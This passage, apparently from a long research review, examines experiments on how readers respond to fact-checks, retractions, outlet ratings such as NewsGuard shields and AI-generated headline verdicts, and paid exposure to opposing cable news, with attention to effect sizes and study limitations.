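| Trump voters | +1.5 points | 3.0 |
| People who did not vote for Trump | +0.5 points | 2.3 |

The effect did not detectably differ by party. If party loyalty had kept Democrats interested in CNN, Republicans should have lost interest, but the estimate for Republicans was slightly positive. Chopra and colleagues found a hint of the expected pattern when they divided people by whether they supported impeachment, with demand rising by 2.5 points among supporters and falling by 1.3 among everyone else. They acknowledge that the experiment was too small to establish this difference.

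The overall result is weaker evidence of indifference to accuracy than it seems. Participants in the control group already thought there was a 49% chance that a CNN article about Trump would contain a false claim, so hearing about one false story raised this only to about 52%. The fall in perceived quality was also only about an eighth of the fall in perceived accuracy among Biden voters who learned of the *Herald*'s left-wing bias, and those voters' sign-ups fell by just 2.6 points. With such a small change in beliefs, demand for CNN would hardly have moved even if people cared a lot about accuracy. Some participants may also have doubted that the story was false, since the researchers relied on a CIA statement.

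Chopra and colleagues point out that an equally small change in beliefs did affect demand in another experiment in the same working paper. They told people that the *New York Times* had reported both of the budget office's main findings about the Trump health plan, one favouring each party. People then thought slightly better of the newspaper, but the share who wanted to read one of its articles fell by 3.5 percentage points, from 27.4%. Across this and several follow-up experiments, with 9,216 people, the share fell by 4.3 points.

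The researchers think that some readers had looked forward to a slanted article. That could explain why Democrats lost interest in a paper they expected to lean their way, but it does less to explain why interest fell about as much among Republicans. The researchers attribute the Republican drop to people who had expected the *Times* to favour Republicans, though they advise caution in reading such patterns. If praise also put people off the *Herald*, fewer people in its comparison groups signed up than would have if they had heard nothing, and a backfire in demand would be even less likely than it appears from the table.

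A third experiment in the working paper, with about 1,500 people, tested reactions to a *Times* headline about the government shutdown of early 2019. The budget office had estimated that the shutdown cost the economy $11 billion, $3 billion of it permanently. Some participants learned that the headline used the larger figure. Democrats rated the paper's quality 0.10 standard deviations lower, but their demand for a *Times* article barely changed (−0.3 points). Republicans' demand fell by 4.8 points, though this was not statistically significant.

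The 2024 article on the *Herald* replaced this working paper and leaves out all three experiments. The CNN result in particular should be given less weight than the *Herald* results, which come from larger changes in people's beliefs and a sharper test of the rival theories.

### Offering to check a favourite outlet's stories

An outside fact-checker could make people's preferred outlet more reliable instead of warning them away from it. *Do People Demand Fact-Checked News?* (Chopra, Haaland and Roth 2021, published in the *Journal of Public Economics* in 2022) tested whether loyal readers would want this. In January and February 2021, the researchers offered Biden voters a weekly newsletter with the top three stories about President Biden's economic relief plan from the liberal television network MSNBC. Half of the participants also read that the researchers would check every story and flag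 any inaccuracies. Both groups were offered the same stories, so readers who didn't care for the flags could ignore them.

Fact-checking made people expect a more accurate newsletter, but it raised average demand by only 1.4 percentage points, from 49.7%. This average combines two opposite reactions.

| Participants and newsletter | Sign-ups without fact-checking | Change with fact-checking |
|---|---|---|
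| "Very liberal" Biden voters, MSNBC | 59.7% | −6.2 points |
| Other Biden voters, MSNBC | 45.0% | +4.5 points |
| All Biden voters, Fox News | 34.3% | +10.0 points |

Both groups expected fact-checking to make the MSNBC newsletter more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations among the very liberal and 0.15 among the others, but the very liberal still wanted the newsletter less when it was fact-checked. Chopra and colleagues call the others moderates, but about nine in ten of them described themselves as liberal, so the comparison is between strong partisans and ordinary ones.

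For 558 of the participants, the newsletter drew on Fox News instead. Fact-checking made it more popular. The estimates were positive for both groups, although there were too few very liberal participants to measure the effect on them reliably. Accuracy and agreement do not conflict here, because Biden voters would presumably like seeing errors flagged in Fox News stories. A company that labels an outlet's errors might therefore attract new readers from the other political side to that outlet while putting off some of its most committed fans.

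Nobody had warned very liberal participants that MSNBC was unreliable, so their reaction was not a backfire. They may have wanted to avoid unwelcome corrections. Some may have seen the offer as an insult to a network they like, or thought the flags would waste their time. The researchers argue that fact-checking did not lower people's opinion of MSNBC, because participants who received the offer expected, if anything, fewer errors from the network. Readers who overestimated their ability to spot errors might have put no value on the service, but that alone would not make them want the newsletter less.

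The study's original plan did not include splitting participants by strength of ideology or analysing only those who passed an attention check. Only 56% of the 8,399 participants passed. The finding about very liberal Democrats therefore needs replicating, and the researchers didn't test Republicans. They also suspect that people might care more about accuracy on subjects such as how well a vaccine works.

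Participants greatly overestimated how many stories contained errors. They expected errors in 30% of the MSNBC stories, but the researchers found them in two of 21, or about 10%. For Fox News, participants expected 72% and the researchers found 11%. Readers who overestimate a rival outlet's errors this much could have reason to think better of it after seeing a careful check.

### When outlets correct themselves

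Outlets sometimes admit their own errors, and readers can hardly dismiss such an admission as a political attack. In the experiment by Freitag and colleagues on the CBC's Islamic State story, the broadcaster's retraction persuaded far more people than a stranger's tweet did. The retraction improved the accuracy of beliefs by 0.91 standard deviations and lowered trust in the CBC by 0.12 standard deviations.

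This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of retractions. The gain is limited to one story, while lower trust could make people slightly less likely to believe the outlet's other stories, most of which are true. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much more people trusted the outlet than it deserved, which the experiment can't show.

An outlet that wants to protect its reputation may do better to stay silent, judging by how much trust fell on a four-point scale in each version of the experiment.

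| What people saw | Gain in accurate belief | Loss of trust in the CBC |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger questioning the story | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| The CBC's retraction | 0.86 | 0.11 |
| The retraction, then the stranger | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| The stranger, then the retraction | 0.57 | 0.14 |

Once the stranger had questioned the story, adding a retraction more than doubled the loss of trust. The loss was about the same when the retraction came first. Freitag and colleagues call this a dilemma, because a retraction informs the public best but loses the outlet more trust than saying nothing. The stranger, however, only asked why the CBC had believed such a source and did not say that the story was false. A critic with proof might reduce trust as much as a retraction does, and the outlet would then gain less by staying silent.

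Beliefs improved less when people saw both the CBC's retraction and the stranger's question than when they saw the retraction alone. The question may have confused them or weakened the effect of the CBC's plain admission.

The retraction improved the accuracy of beliefs about the story by 0.95 points among Democrats and independents and by about 0.73 among Republicans. The stranger's question had no measurable effect on Republicans' beliefs. Both groups lost similar amounts of trust in the CBC, except that Republicans lost less when the stranger's message came before the retraction. The story had no obvious link to American party politics, so party loyalty probably does not explain the gap in beliefs.

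Retractions lowered trust most among people who trusted the news media most. The estimates imply that someone with a "great deal" of trust in the media lowered her rating of the CBC by about a third of a point after the retraction, while someone with no trust in the media barely changed it. Part of the difference may arise because ratings at the bottom of the scale could not fall much further. The result matches ordinary updating, in which bad news about an outlet matters most to people who thought well of it, and is the opposite of what one would expect if trusting readers defended a criticised outlet.

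People say they value outlets that admit mistakes, but they don't seem to trust them much more for it. Freitag and colleagues cite a Swedish experiment in which news about the cost of a water park earned no more trust with a correction attached than without one. Their own experiment measured trust only within minutes of the retraction.

### What a newsletter offer reveals about habits

The *Herald* experiments measured a real choice, whether to sign up for a newsletter, which seems to reflect wider demand for news. In a separate test with 298 people, those who signed up for a similar newsletter from the *New York Times* were willing to pay 26% more for a year's subscription to the paper than those who declined. This shows that keener readers are more likely to sign up, but not that a warning which reduces sign-ups would also reduce subscriptions.

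Most participants were also not regular readers of the *Herald*, so they had to decide whether to start receiving it. Someone who opens Daily Kos every morning or has a subscription that renews automatically can continue without making a decision, so a warning that puts off new readers may affect her much less. Her long experience of the site should also make her opinion of it harder to change. These differences suggest that the experiments overstate how much a single warning would reduce the audience of an outlet people already use.

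Attachment could also change the balance between the two motives. A loyal reader may enjoy agreement more than the average voter does, as the very liberal Democrats in the fact-checking study seemed to. Others may read a site out of routine and care little about its slant. Researchers would need to track what regular readers do over weeks or months, and Chopra and colleagues recommend using browsing data. Another way to disrupt an established habit is to pay people to change outlets, as one field experiment did when it paid Fox News viewers to watch CNN.

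The *Herald* experiments also had no outside rater. Participants saw the budget office's figures, saw which ones the newspaper had printed, and reached their own conclusion. In a follow-up with 388 people, 54% of those who learned of a selective article attributed it to political bias without any prompting, compared with 12% of those who learned of a balanced one. A sceptical reader who sees a red label can blame NewsGuard instead of the outlet. The experiments therefore show what people do once they see a fault in an outlet, but not how many would believe a label that asserted one.

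*News Customization with AI* (Chopra, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) reports large field experiments with an app that let users change how an article was written, for example how much opinion it contained, while the event it described stayed the same. A significant minority wanted news that matched their politics, but most users wanted less opinion and more fact, and this preference lasted over time. This is more encouraging than the *Herald* results, but users of the app could cut the opinion from a story without giving up a familiar outlet, whereas people who learn that their favourite site is unreliable usually have to accept it as it is or switch to another.

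Even a fair rating may not describe what a particular reader sees. According to *News Consumption in the Digital Age* (Capozza, Haaland and colleagues, 2026), outlets now collect detailed data on their readers and use it to tailor the news each one gets. All subscribers to the *Herald* newsletter received the same three articles, but two regular readers of the same website might see quite different ones, and one of them could reasonably find that a rating of the whole site doesn't fit her experience.

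## Experiments with ratings shown beside headlines

Participants in the *Boston Herald* experiments could see the newspaper's omission for themselves, but readers of a verdict display mostly have to take the rater's word. Researchers can test such a display cheaply by showing people headlines in a survey, putting a rating of the outlet beside some of them, and comparing the answers with those of people who saw no ratings.

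### Red and green marks

Gallup/Knight Foundation's *Assessing the Effect of News Source Ratings on News Content* (2018) describes an experiment of this kind with 2,010 American adults. Participants rated the accuracy of 12 headlines from 1 to 5 and indicated whether they would read, like or share each story. Six stories were true and came from reliable outlets such as *National Review*, Vox and the *Baltimore Sun*. The other six were false and came from unreliable sites. Three of the false stories suited Republican views, including one about a Muslim bakery that refused to make an American flag cake for a veteran, and three suited Democratic views.

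A control group of 603 people saw no ratings. A second group saw "News Source Rating: GREEN" or "RED" under each outlet's name, and a third saw the same ratings plus a button that opened a short account of the outlet's history, practices and financing. In both rated groups, two of the false headlines were labeled "NOT YET RATED" instead of red.

Without ratings, people scored true stories (3.03) only slightly higher than false ones (2.81). Green marks raised the score for true stories to 3.35, and red marks lowered the score for false ones to 2.48, or to 2.40 with the button. The table shows how each party scored the false headlines.

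| Readers and the false headlines they rated | No rating | Red mark | Red mark and button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans, right-leaning headlines | 3.34 | 2.83 | 2.77 |
| Democrats, left-leaning headlines | 3.02 | 2.62 | 2.47 |
| Republicans, left-leaning headlines | 2.50 | 2.27 | 2.20 |
| Democrats, right-leaning headlines | 2.57 | 2.29 | 2.20 |

The ratings did not backfire in any group. With the two rated groups combined, red marks lowered Republicans' belief in right-leaning falsehoods by 0.54 points and Democrats' belief in left-leaning ones by 0.47. The marks had less effect on headlines that suited the other party, though people already believed those less, which left less room for a drop. The researchers suggest that a general rating of a site may feel less threatening than a direct contradiction of something a reader believes. They also acknowledge that the stories may not have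 challenged anyone's deepest convictions.

Only 35% of the people who had the button ever clicked it. Members of both parties clicked it more often on false headlines that suited their own side (19.8% against 15.5% for Democrats, 13.1% against 10.4% for Republicans). The researchers take this as a sign of critical thinking, but some people may have been looking for a reason to dismiss the rating. If so, they seldom found one, because the group with the button believed red-marked headlines slightly less than the group without it.

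### Did Republicans' behaviour change?

Across the whole sample, a red mark reduced the share of false stories that people said they would read from 49.0% to 42.8%, or to 39.8% with the button. Democrats became less willing to read them, but the changes in Republicans' willingness to read, like or share were not statistically significant. Poynter (2018) reported this as no change in Republicans' behaviour, and Gallup/Knight described their willingness as "equal" with and without the mark.

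The data don't support such a strong claim. There were only 198 Republicans in the control group, and 202 and 268 in the rated groups. By a rough calculation, the margin of error for a change in Republicans' reading of right-leaning falsehoods would be between 6 and 10 percentage points, depending on how consistently each person answered. The experiment could therefore easily have missed a fall as large as the average one. A significant change among Democrats and a non-significant one among Republicans also doesn't show that the parties differ. The Republican result resembles the pattern in the *Herald* experiments, where perceived reliability fell more than demand, but it is weak evidence for that pattern. The experiment also measured only what people said they would do, not what they did.

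Another reported comparison makes the marks look more effective than they were. In the control group, 44% of people said they would share at least one false story, while 34% of people in the rated groups said they would share at least one red-marked story. But the rated groups saw only four red-marked stories, while the control group saw six false ones. If all six false stories are counted in every group, the difference is only 44% versus 41%, as Gallup/Knight Foundation acknowledges in a footnote.

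When the researchers asked people why they would share one red-marked story, 49% wanted to spread its message and 14% wanted to point out that it was inaccurate. Some of the first group presumably doubted the site but liked the message.

### How favourable the test was

The ratings in the experiment came from NewsGuard, which the Knight Foundation funds, as a footnote discloses. The funding doesn't invalidate a randomised comparison, but the conditions favoured the ratings because every red-marked story was false and every green-marked story was true, so anyone who followed the marks became more accurate. The experiment can't show whether a red mark would make people wrongly reject the true stories that low-rated sites also publish.

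The instructions also described the rater as a team of experienced journalists, two of whom had independently assessed each site. Participants who later remembered that journalists had made the ratings scored red-marked headlines 0.26 points lower than those who didn't. The researchers conclude that labels should clearly credit journalists. This doesn't follow, because participants weren't randomly assigned to remember, and those who paid attention to the instructions probably paid more attention to the marks.

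Even among those who remembered, only 44% of Republicans had at least a fair amount of confidence in the ratings, compared with 59% of Democrats. Yet Republicans lowered their belief in false claims that suited their politics at least as much as Democrats did. Martel and Rand likewise found that warnings on individual headlines affect people who distrust fact-checkers, though less than they affect others.

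The experiment also asked whether people would trust a social media platform or news aggregator more or less if it used the ratings. Of the participants, 61% expected no change, 26% expected to trust it more and 13% expected to trust it less. Very conservative participants were less likely than others to expect an increase. A platform that adopts the ratings might therefore gain trust overall but lose some among readers whose preferred sites it most often rates poorly.

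### Stars from fact-checkers and from the public

In *Displaying News Source Trustworthiness Ratings Reduces Sharing Intentions for False News Posts*, Celadin, Capraro and colleagues (2023) tested ratings of one to five stars, which can show degrees of reliability that a two-colour mark can't. Their 1,627 American participants saw 24 real headlines, half of them true, and indicated how likely they would be to share each one. One group saw outlet ratings from eight professional fact-checkers, another saw ratings from 970 laypeople, and a control group saw none. In the first two groups, only half of the headlines carried ratings.

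The table gives changes from the control group, on a scale where 0 means "extremely unlikely" to share and 100 means "extremely likely".

| Headlines | Fact-checkers' stars | Laypeople's stars |
|---|---|---|
| False, with stars | −8.4 | −4.2 |
| False, without stars | −6.4 | −3.5 |
| True, with stars | +0.6 | +1.1 |
| True, without stars | −1.9 | −0.2 |

The stars did not significantly change sharing of true headlines, so they made people more selective without making them share less of everything. Fact-checkers' stars reduced sharing of false headlines about twice as much as laypeople's did. There was no sign in the experiment that users would reject expert ratings, which could be a reason for a platform to prefer the public's. The results did not differ significantly by party. Fact-checkers' stars improved sharing discernment more for headlines that suited the participant's own side than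 for other headlines.

The second row of the table is more surprising, because headlines without stars got about three-quarters of the benefit of headlines with them. Celadin and colleagues think that seeing some ratings prompts people to consider accuracy in general. The accuracy reminder in the Dartmouth experiment on hostility had a similar purpose, but its effect was smaller and less certain. Participants may also have learned from the one-star headlines what a dubious site looks like and recognised others like it. The researchers designed the experiment to measure this spillover but forgot to include it in their preregistered plan, so the result needs replicating.

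### The implied truth effect

Warning labels could also raise belief in stories without them. If a platform warns readers about some false stories, readers may assume that it has checked the rest and found nothing wrong. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) named this reaction in *The Implied Truth Effect* and showed that a Bayesian reader would have it. It differs from a backfire effect because the warning still lowers belief in the story that carries it.

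Suppose a reader thinks a headline has probability p of being true, that fact-checkers have checked it with probability c, and that they reach the wrong verdict with probability e. When she sees no warning, her belief becomes

P(true | no warning) = p(1 − ce) ÷ [p(1 − ce) + (1 − p)(1 − c(1 − e))].

With invented values of p = 0.4, c = 0.5 and e = 0.1, the missing warning raises her belief in the headline from 0.40 to 0.54. If she thinks fact-checkers check only one headline in twenty, it rises to 0.41. The effect therefore depends on how much checking readers think takes place. If the platform also marks the true stories it has checked, an unmarked story must be unchecked, and her belief stays at 0.40.

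In the first of two experiments, 5,271 American online workers judged headlines, and some of them saw the tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on half of the false ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the tag lowered belief in a false headline from 0.220 to 0.187. Belief in headlines without a tag rose slightly, from 0.220 to 0.229 for false ones and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true ones. Both effects were small, possibly because many people didn't notice the tag. The tag lowered belief about twice as much when the headline suited the participant's politics, so this experiment found no backfire either.

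The second experiment used a red "FALSE" stamp across the picture, and 1,568 people said whether they would consider sharing each headline. A third group also saw "TRUE" stamps on most of the true headlines. The table gives the percentage of headlines that people would consider sharing.

| Headlines | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | – | 16.1 | 13.7 |
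| False, not stamped | 29.8 | 36.2 | 26.9 |
| True, not stamped | 40.9 | 44.5 | 35.2 |
| True, stamped | – | – | 46.0 |

When only false headlines carried stamps, unstamped headlines benefited, and the false ones among them gained more than the true ones. Adding "TRUE" stamps removed this benefit, as the model predicts. In their explanations, 38% of people who saw only "FALSE" stamps thought unstamped headlines had passed a check, compared with 16% of those who saw both kinds, which also fits the model. However, the "TRUE" stamps made people less willing to share true headlines that nobody had checked, which could hurt small outlets that no one has rated.

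On these figures, each stamped false headline loses 13.7 points and each unstamped one gains 6.4, so a platform would have to stamp about a third of its false headlines to cancel out the gains. Pennycook and colleagues point out that the gain might shrink if people knew how few headlines fact-checkers can examine. Participants in this experiment had read that Snopes, a fact-checking site, had checked 75% of the headlines.

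The experiments on source labels found no implied truth effect. In Gallup/Knight Foundation's experiment, belief in the "not yet rated" false headlines fell by about 0.09 points, and in the star experiment the unrated false headlines also did worse. This fits the Bayesian explanation, because people in both experiments saw good ratings as well as bad ones, so a missing rating didn't suggest approval. Gallup/Knight also instructed people to infer nothing from a missing rating. The risk of an implied truth effect is greater for a platform that marks only its worst sources. Labeling outlets is also more practical than labeling stories, because there are far fewer outlets and a rater can hope to cover most of the important ones.

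### Labels that go unnoticed

Survey experiments often draw more attention to a label than a real feed would. *State media tagging does not affect perceived tweet accuracy* (Betzer, Booth and colleagues, 2025) copied the design Twitter used in 2022, when it put the words "state-affiliated media" in small grey type under the names of government-controlled outlets. The 2,555 American participants rated claims from 16 tweets, six of which appeared to come from *Global Times*, a Chinese state outlet. Some participants saw a tag naming China, and others saw a tag naming Serbia or no country. Another group saw no state-media tags but did see a blue "False information" label under the false tweets.

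The state-media tags had no measurable effect on belief in the false tweets, which averaged 1.92 out of 4 without tags and 1.96 with them. The fact-check labels lowered average belief to 1.73. Neither the tags nor the labels lowered trust in *Global Times*, even though people who saw the labels had just seen three of its tweets marked false. Correcting individual stories doesn't necessarily lower trust in the outlet, at least after three corrections.

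Most participants apparently never noticed the tags. Between 15% and 31% correctly recalled them, depending on the version, compared with 52% for the fact-check label. Yet 84% could pick out a tweet they had seen, so most had paid attention to the content. In two experiments, Peacock, Masullo and Stroud (2022, *The effect of news labels on perceived credibility*) also found that labels on news stories drew little attention and didn't change how credible the stories seemed. A label that explained the type of story was easier to remember.

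One result in the state-media experiment does look like backfire. About a third of participants had said beforehand that they trusted state-affiliated media at least moderately. In this group, the tags naming China or Serbia raised belief in the false tweets by about 0.12 points on the four-point scale. Betzer and colleagues, who had not planned this analysis, suspect that some people misunderstood the term or took it as a sign of legitimacy, perhaps thinking of the BBC. Someone who believes a tweet more because she sees state ownership as a recommendation isn't defying a warning, since the tag states only who owns the outlet, whereas the label "unreliable" would be harder to read as a recommendation.

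### Ratings from an AI system

A language model can rate headlines far faster than journalists can, and some readers may think it is nonpartisan. Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025), in *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, showed 1,000 people 21 political headlines each. One group saw a verdict from ChatGPT, which marked each headline "accurate", "somewhat accurate", "unverified" or "inaccurate". Another saw a political-bias label from Ground News, a company that classifies outlets by their leaning. A third saw reversed Ground News labels, and a fourth saw no label. Everyone rated each headline's accuracy and how likely they were to share it, from 0 to 10.

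- Liberals responded most strongly to ChatGPT's negative verdicts. The Ground News labels also raised their accuracy ratings.
- Moderates responded to both kinds of label. They were also the only group that clearly preferred headlines matching their own politics, which for them meant centrist ones.
- Conservatives responded to ChatGPT more moderately than liberals did, but they still followed it. Ground News labels persuaded them much less and made them less willing to share.

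When ChatGPT marked a headline from a reader's own side "inaccurate", the headline's rating fell sharply, so on average people did not resist its verdicts on their own side's stories. The paper's title overstates its results, though. Averaged over all headlines, the Ground News labels raised perceived accuracy slightly more than ChatGPT did, while ChatGPT had the larger effect on sharing. The ChatGPT labels also rate a headline's accuracy, whereas the Ground News labels rate the outlet's leaning, which conservatives may have good reason to ignore when judging accuracy.

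ChatGPT's verdicts were also not randomly assigned to headlines. The headlines it marked accurate were probably more plausible to begin with, so some of the gap between "accurate" and "inaccurate" headlines would have existed without any labels.

*Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* is a closer comparison because it varied who issued the warnings on false posts. Warnings from AI, fact-checkers, other users and the platform all reduced trust in the posts. The AI warnings had a slightly larger effect, but the advantage was not robust, and the effects on sharing were smaller. For single posts, the presence of a warning seems to matter more than its source. Both experiments tested ratings of individual posts or headlines, and neither involved an AI system condemning an outlet.

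### Few participants had a favourite to defend

Most of the sites that received bad ratings in these experiments were little known. Gallup/Knight's red marks went to sites such as the Boston Tribune, which sounded like a city newspaper but wasn't one, and TD Alliance, which forwarded visitors to a satirical Facebook page. The false headlines in the star experiment came from seven fringe sites, including now8news.com and clashdaily.com. Only 12.6% of participants in the state-media experiment had heard of *Global Times*, about the same as the 12.3% who claimed to know an outlet the researchers had made up.

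Under the formula for incomplete trust, a label's effect depends heavily on what the reader already thinks of the site. Suppose a reader trusts the rater at 0.8 and, knowing nothing about a site, thinks it equally likely to be reliable or unreliable. With the error rates from the earlier worked example, a red mark raises her belief that the site is unreliable from 0.50 to 0.78 and lowers her trust in the rater only to 0.69. The devoted fan in that example changed her belief only about a third as much and lost more than half of her trust in the rater. Experiments with obscure sites therefore probably overstate how much a label would change a loyal reader's belief and understate how much trust the rater would lose.

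Duncan (2020), in *What's in a label?*, tried to bring partisan loyalty into the experiment by inventing two news brands, Liberal Ink and Conservative Ink, each with its party's animal as a logo. Each of the 390 participants read a political story from one brand and rated the story's credibility. They then read that an algorithm had assessed the story, learned how to interpret the algorithm's up and down arrows, and saw the story again with more down arrows than up. The average credibility rating fell from 3.18 to 2.75 out of 5. Readers whose politics matched the brand's did not resist the label measurably more than others.

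The fall is hard to interpret because every participant saw the label, so there was no comparison group that rated the story twice without it. People who read an explanation of a bad rating and then answer the same question again may also guess what the researcher expects. But 107 participants wrongly remembered the label as positive, which probably weakened its effect. The experiment could also have missed a modest difference between the political groups because each had so few people.

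Duncan also found that a story was more credible when it criticised the brand's own side (3.25 against 3.10), and this advantage remained after the label appeared. Lee and colleagues similarly suggest that a fact-checker seems more objective when it faults its own party. An outlet that sometimes criticises its own side might therefore be better protected against a bad rating.

Participants first encountered Conservative Ink in the survey, so they had no long-standing loyalty to it. Duncan cautions that labels may work differently on familiar brands such as CNN and Fox News, which people have watched for years. Gallup/Knight's participants didn't know the raters either, an anonymous panel of journalists, and had no reason to think the panel had mistreated their side. Gallup/Knight Foundation warned that ratings would probably stop working across the political spectrum once people saw the rater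 as biased.

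## Field experiments on everyday news use

Field experiments change part of participants' ordinary news use, such as what their browser displays or which channel they watch in the evening, and then follow them for weeks or months. Participants may have a news habit to give up, unlike people who rate headlines from sites they have never heard of. Researchers can use these experiments to study how people respond to criticism of a favourite outlet, but only if they recruit people who have one and test something that criticises it.

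### A month with NewsGuard in the browser

Aslett and colleagues surveyed 3,862 American adults between 28 May and 9 June 2020 and offered a randomly chosen group an incentive to install NewsGuard's browser extension. They surveyed 3,337 of the same people again in late June. They also had browsing records for 968 participants who had already agreed to run tracking software on their computers. These records contained nearly 12 million entries.

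The labels functioned for three to four weeks. On 1 July NewsGuard began charging $2.99 a month, and for anyone who didn't pay, the shields stayed visible but their colours no longer meant anything. The researchers kept recording people's browsing until 13 July to see whether any effect outlasted the labels.

The researchers measured the quality of each participant's news diet in five ways: the average NewsGuard score of the sites visited, the number of visits to reliable and to unreliable sites, and the share of visits to each. None changed measurably, either while the labels were active or afterwards. In the second survey, participants judged ten popular claims about the Black Lives Matter movement and COVID-19, six of them false. The labels didn't change belief in the false claims or the true ones.

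| Outcome | Size of the estimated effects, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Quality of news diet | Below 0.08 |
| Trust in the media and in selected reliable outlets | Below 0.05 |
| Belief in the true and false claims | Below 0.03 |
| Trust in institutions, concern about fake news | Below 0.03 |

The researchers say they can rule out average effects of 0.07 standard deviations on survey answers and 0.09 on browsing. If answers on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 20, an effect of 0.07 would be 1.4 points. The experiment had about an 80% chance of detecting effects of these sizes, so it could have missed one, but it would almost certainly have detected one twice as large.

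The averages include people who accepted the offer but never used the extension. When the researchers checked, 95% of the group had the extension running at the start, and 80% had it running both then and in the last week. Elsewhere, the paper reports that only 57% of those who completed both surveys installed it. If the lower figure is right, the limits for people who used the extension would be about 0.12 and 0.16, which are still small.

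Few users turned against the rater. Among those who installed the extension and answered the second survey, 94% felt neutral or positive about it, and 41% liked it a little or a lot. But the researchers had asked people beforehand whether they would install a browser extension, and chose their sample to maximize installations. People who think fact-checkers are political operatives were probably less likely to take part.

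In the star-rating experiment by Celadin and colleagues, labels on outlets made people less willing to share false headlines. Aslett and colleagues suggest that labels may affect sharing more than reading because sharing a falsehood can damage a person's reputation, while nobody else sees what they read.

### The readers with the worst news diets

After finding no average effect, the researchers divided participants into tenths by the quality of their news diet before the experiment. In the lowest tenth, the extension raised the average reliability score of the news people read by 5.4% while the labels were active and by 8.6% in the two weeks after 1 July. If this group's average score had been 70, the gains would be about 4 and 6 points. Regression to the mean can't easily explain the gains, because scores in the lowest tenth of the control group should have risen too.

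The researchers think the second figure may be larger because people had seen more labels by then and learned from them. Chance is also a plausible explanation, since the researchers had not planned the comparison and the lowest tenth of 968 people is fewer than 100, divided between two groups. Still, if red shields commonly made devoted readers of bad sites more devoted, the quality of the news this lowest tenth read should have fallen, and the researchers estimated that it rose. They found no effect on the quality of the news read by older people, Republicans or people with poor digital skills.

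### Why the average says little about backfire

Most participants had no favourite outlet that NewsGuard rated unreliable. In the two to three weeks before the experiment, more than 65% of the tracked participants visited no unreliable sites, and fewer than 12% made at least one in twenty of their news visits to such sites. The average NewsGuard score of participants' news was 87.6 out of 100, and only 1.5% of participants had an average below 60.

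Participants may also have seen few labels. The median participant spent only a few seconds a day on Google's results pages, where several shields can appear at once. The researchers recorded which pages people opened, not what appeared on their screens, so they could not tell how often participants saw a red shield and scrolled past it.

In a sample like this, an average can hide a substantial backfire. Suppose that a tenth of the participants regularly read a red-shield site, that the label made them read it half a standard deviation more, and that nobody else changed. The average effect would be 0.05 standard deviations, too small for the experiment to detect reliably. The trust questions covered only the media in general and outlets that NewsGuard rated as reliable, so they would not have shown whether Daily Kos readers trusted the site more after seeing its red shield.

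In 2020 Fox News, the main news source for many conservatives, also had a green shield from NewsGuard, so regular readers of its website who used the extension saw it marked as reliable. For them, the experiment tested the effect of praise for their source, which gave them no reason to defend the site or resent NewsGuard.

The rating has since changed at least twice. In July 2022, NewsGuard (2022) lowered the Fox News website to 57 and gave it a red rating for the first time. Its analysts had found that the site now heavily promoted the network's opinion programmes and left false claims by hosts such as Tucker Carlson and Sean Hannity uncorrected. NewsGuard also downgraded MSNBC's website to red that week, with a score of 52. Maher later reported in *Press Gazette* that NewsGuard had reaffirmed both downgrades. By November 2024, Fox's rating had recovered. Crovitz (2024), in *NewsGuard Statement*,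 named Fox among the conservative brands that NewsGuard rated as credible and said that it outscored MSNBC. Crovitz is NewsGuard's co-chief executive and was answering political criticism, but the company is a good source for its own current ratings.

If the same extension had been tested in the autumn of 2022, it would therefore have labeled the websites of two of the country's largest cable news networks unreliable, one on the left and one on the right. That would have been a much better test of backfire than the one in 2020.

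### Paying Fox News viewers to watch CNN

The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla recruited a loyal audience but used no labels. They describe the procedure in an interview with Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight*. The researchers used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox News and almost no CNN or MSNBC. They wrote to these households offering a paid survey, then asked those who replied to choose up to seven prime-time hours a week when they would be willing to watch CNN. From those who agreed, they selected a group at random and paid its members $15 an hour to watch from 31 August to 25 September 2020.

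Lempinen's *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* (2022) reports that the 763 participants watched an average of 14 hours of Fox's prime-time programmes a week. Pekary adds in CJR's *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (2022) that 92% called themselves Republicans. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*, 304 were paid to watch CNN and 459 were not. Paid viewers had to pass quizzes about the programmes to collect their money. On average, they answered 12.4 of 15 questions correctly and watched 5.8 hours of CNN a week for four weeks.

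In a statement quoted by the fact-checking site Truth or Fiction, Broockman and Kalla said they never told paid viewers to stop watching Fox. They say that viewing of Fox did fall, however, so the experiment measures the effect of watching a lot more CNN and somewhat less Fox.

| Question | Paid viewers compared with unpaid viewers |
|---|---|
| Biden's supporters are happy when police officers get shot | 10 points less likely to believe it |
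| Containing violent protesters matters more than the coronavirus | 11 points less likely to agree |
| If Biden wins, Black Lives Matter activists will shoot many more police | 13 points less likely to agree |
| If Donald Trump did something bad, Fox News would discuss it | 0.20 standard deviations more disagreement |
| Warmth towards Trump | 3 points lower |
| Opinion of CNN | No measurable change |
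| Vote in the 2020 presidential election | No measurable change |

The viewers paid to watch CNN also learned more of the facts that CNN covered heavily and fewer of those that Fox covered heavily. They became more supportive of voting by mail. Their attitudes to race, policing and climate change hardly changed, and they remained Republicans.

Broockman and Kalla had thought these viewers might resist CNN completely, because most were Trump supporters who had heard him attack the network for years. A summary of *Watching Opposing News Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, the version published in the *Journal of Politics* in 2025, presents the result as evidence against the prediction that opposing news deepens division. The experiment is evidence against backfire among loyal viewers on average, but it is weaker evidence about the most hostile of them, because everyone in it had already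 agreed to watch CNN for money.

The effects were substantial three days after the payments ended. Two months later, Lempinen reports, the viewers had returned almost entirely to their earlier viewing habits and opinions. Most of them went back to Fox even though the month of paid viewing had shown them that it left things out.

### Finding an omission and being told of one

Broockman and Kalla say Fox and CNN engaged in "partisan coverage filtering", in which each network reports the facts that suit its side and leaves out the others. Fox gave little coverage to the Trump administration's mistakes in the pandemic. According to CJR, Kalla told CNN's media programme that Fox had given about fifteen times as much coverage as CNN to the Abraham Accords, in which Israel normalised relations with the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

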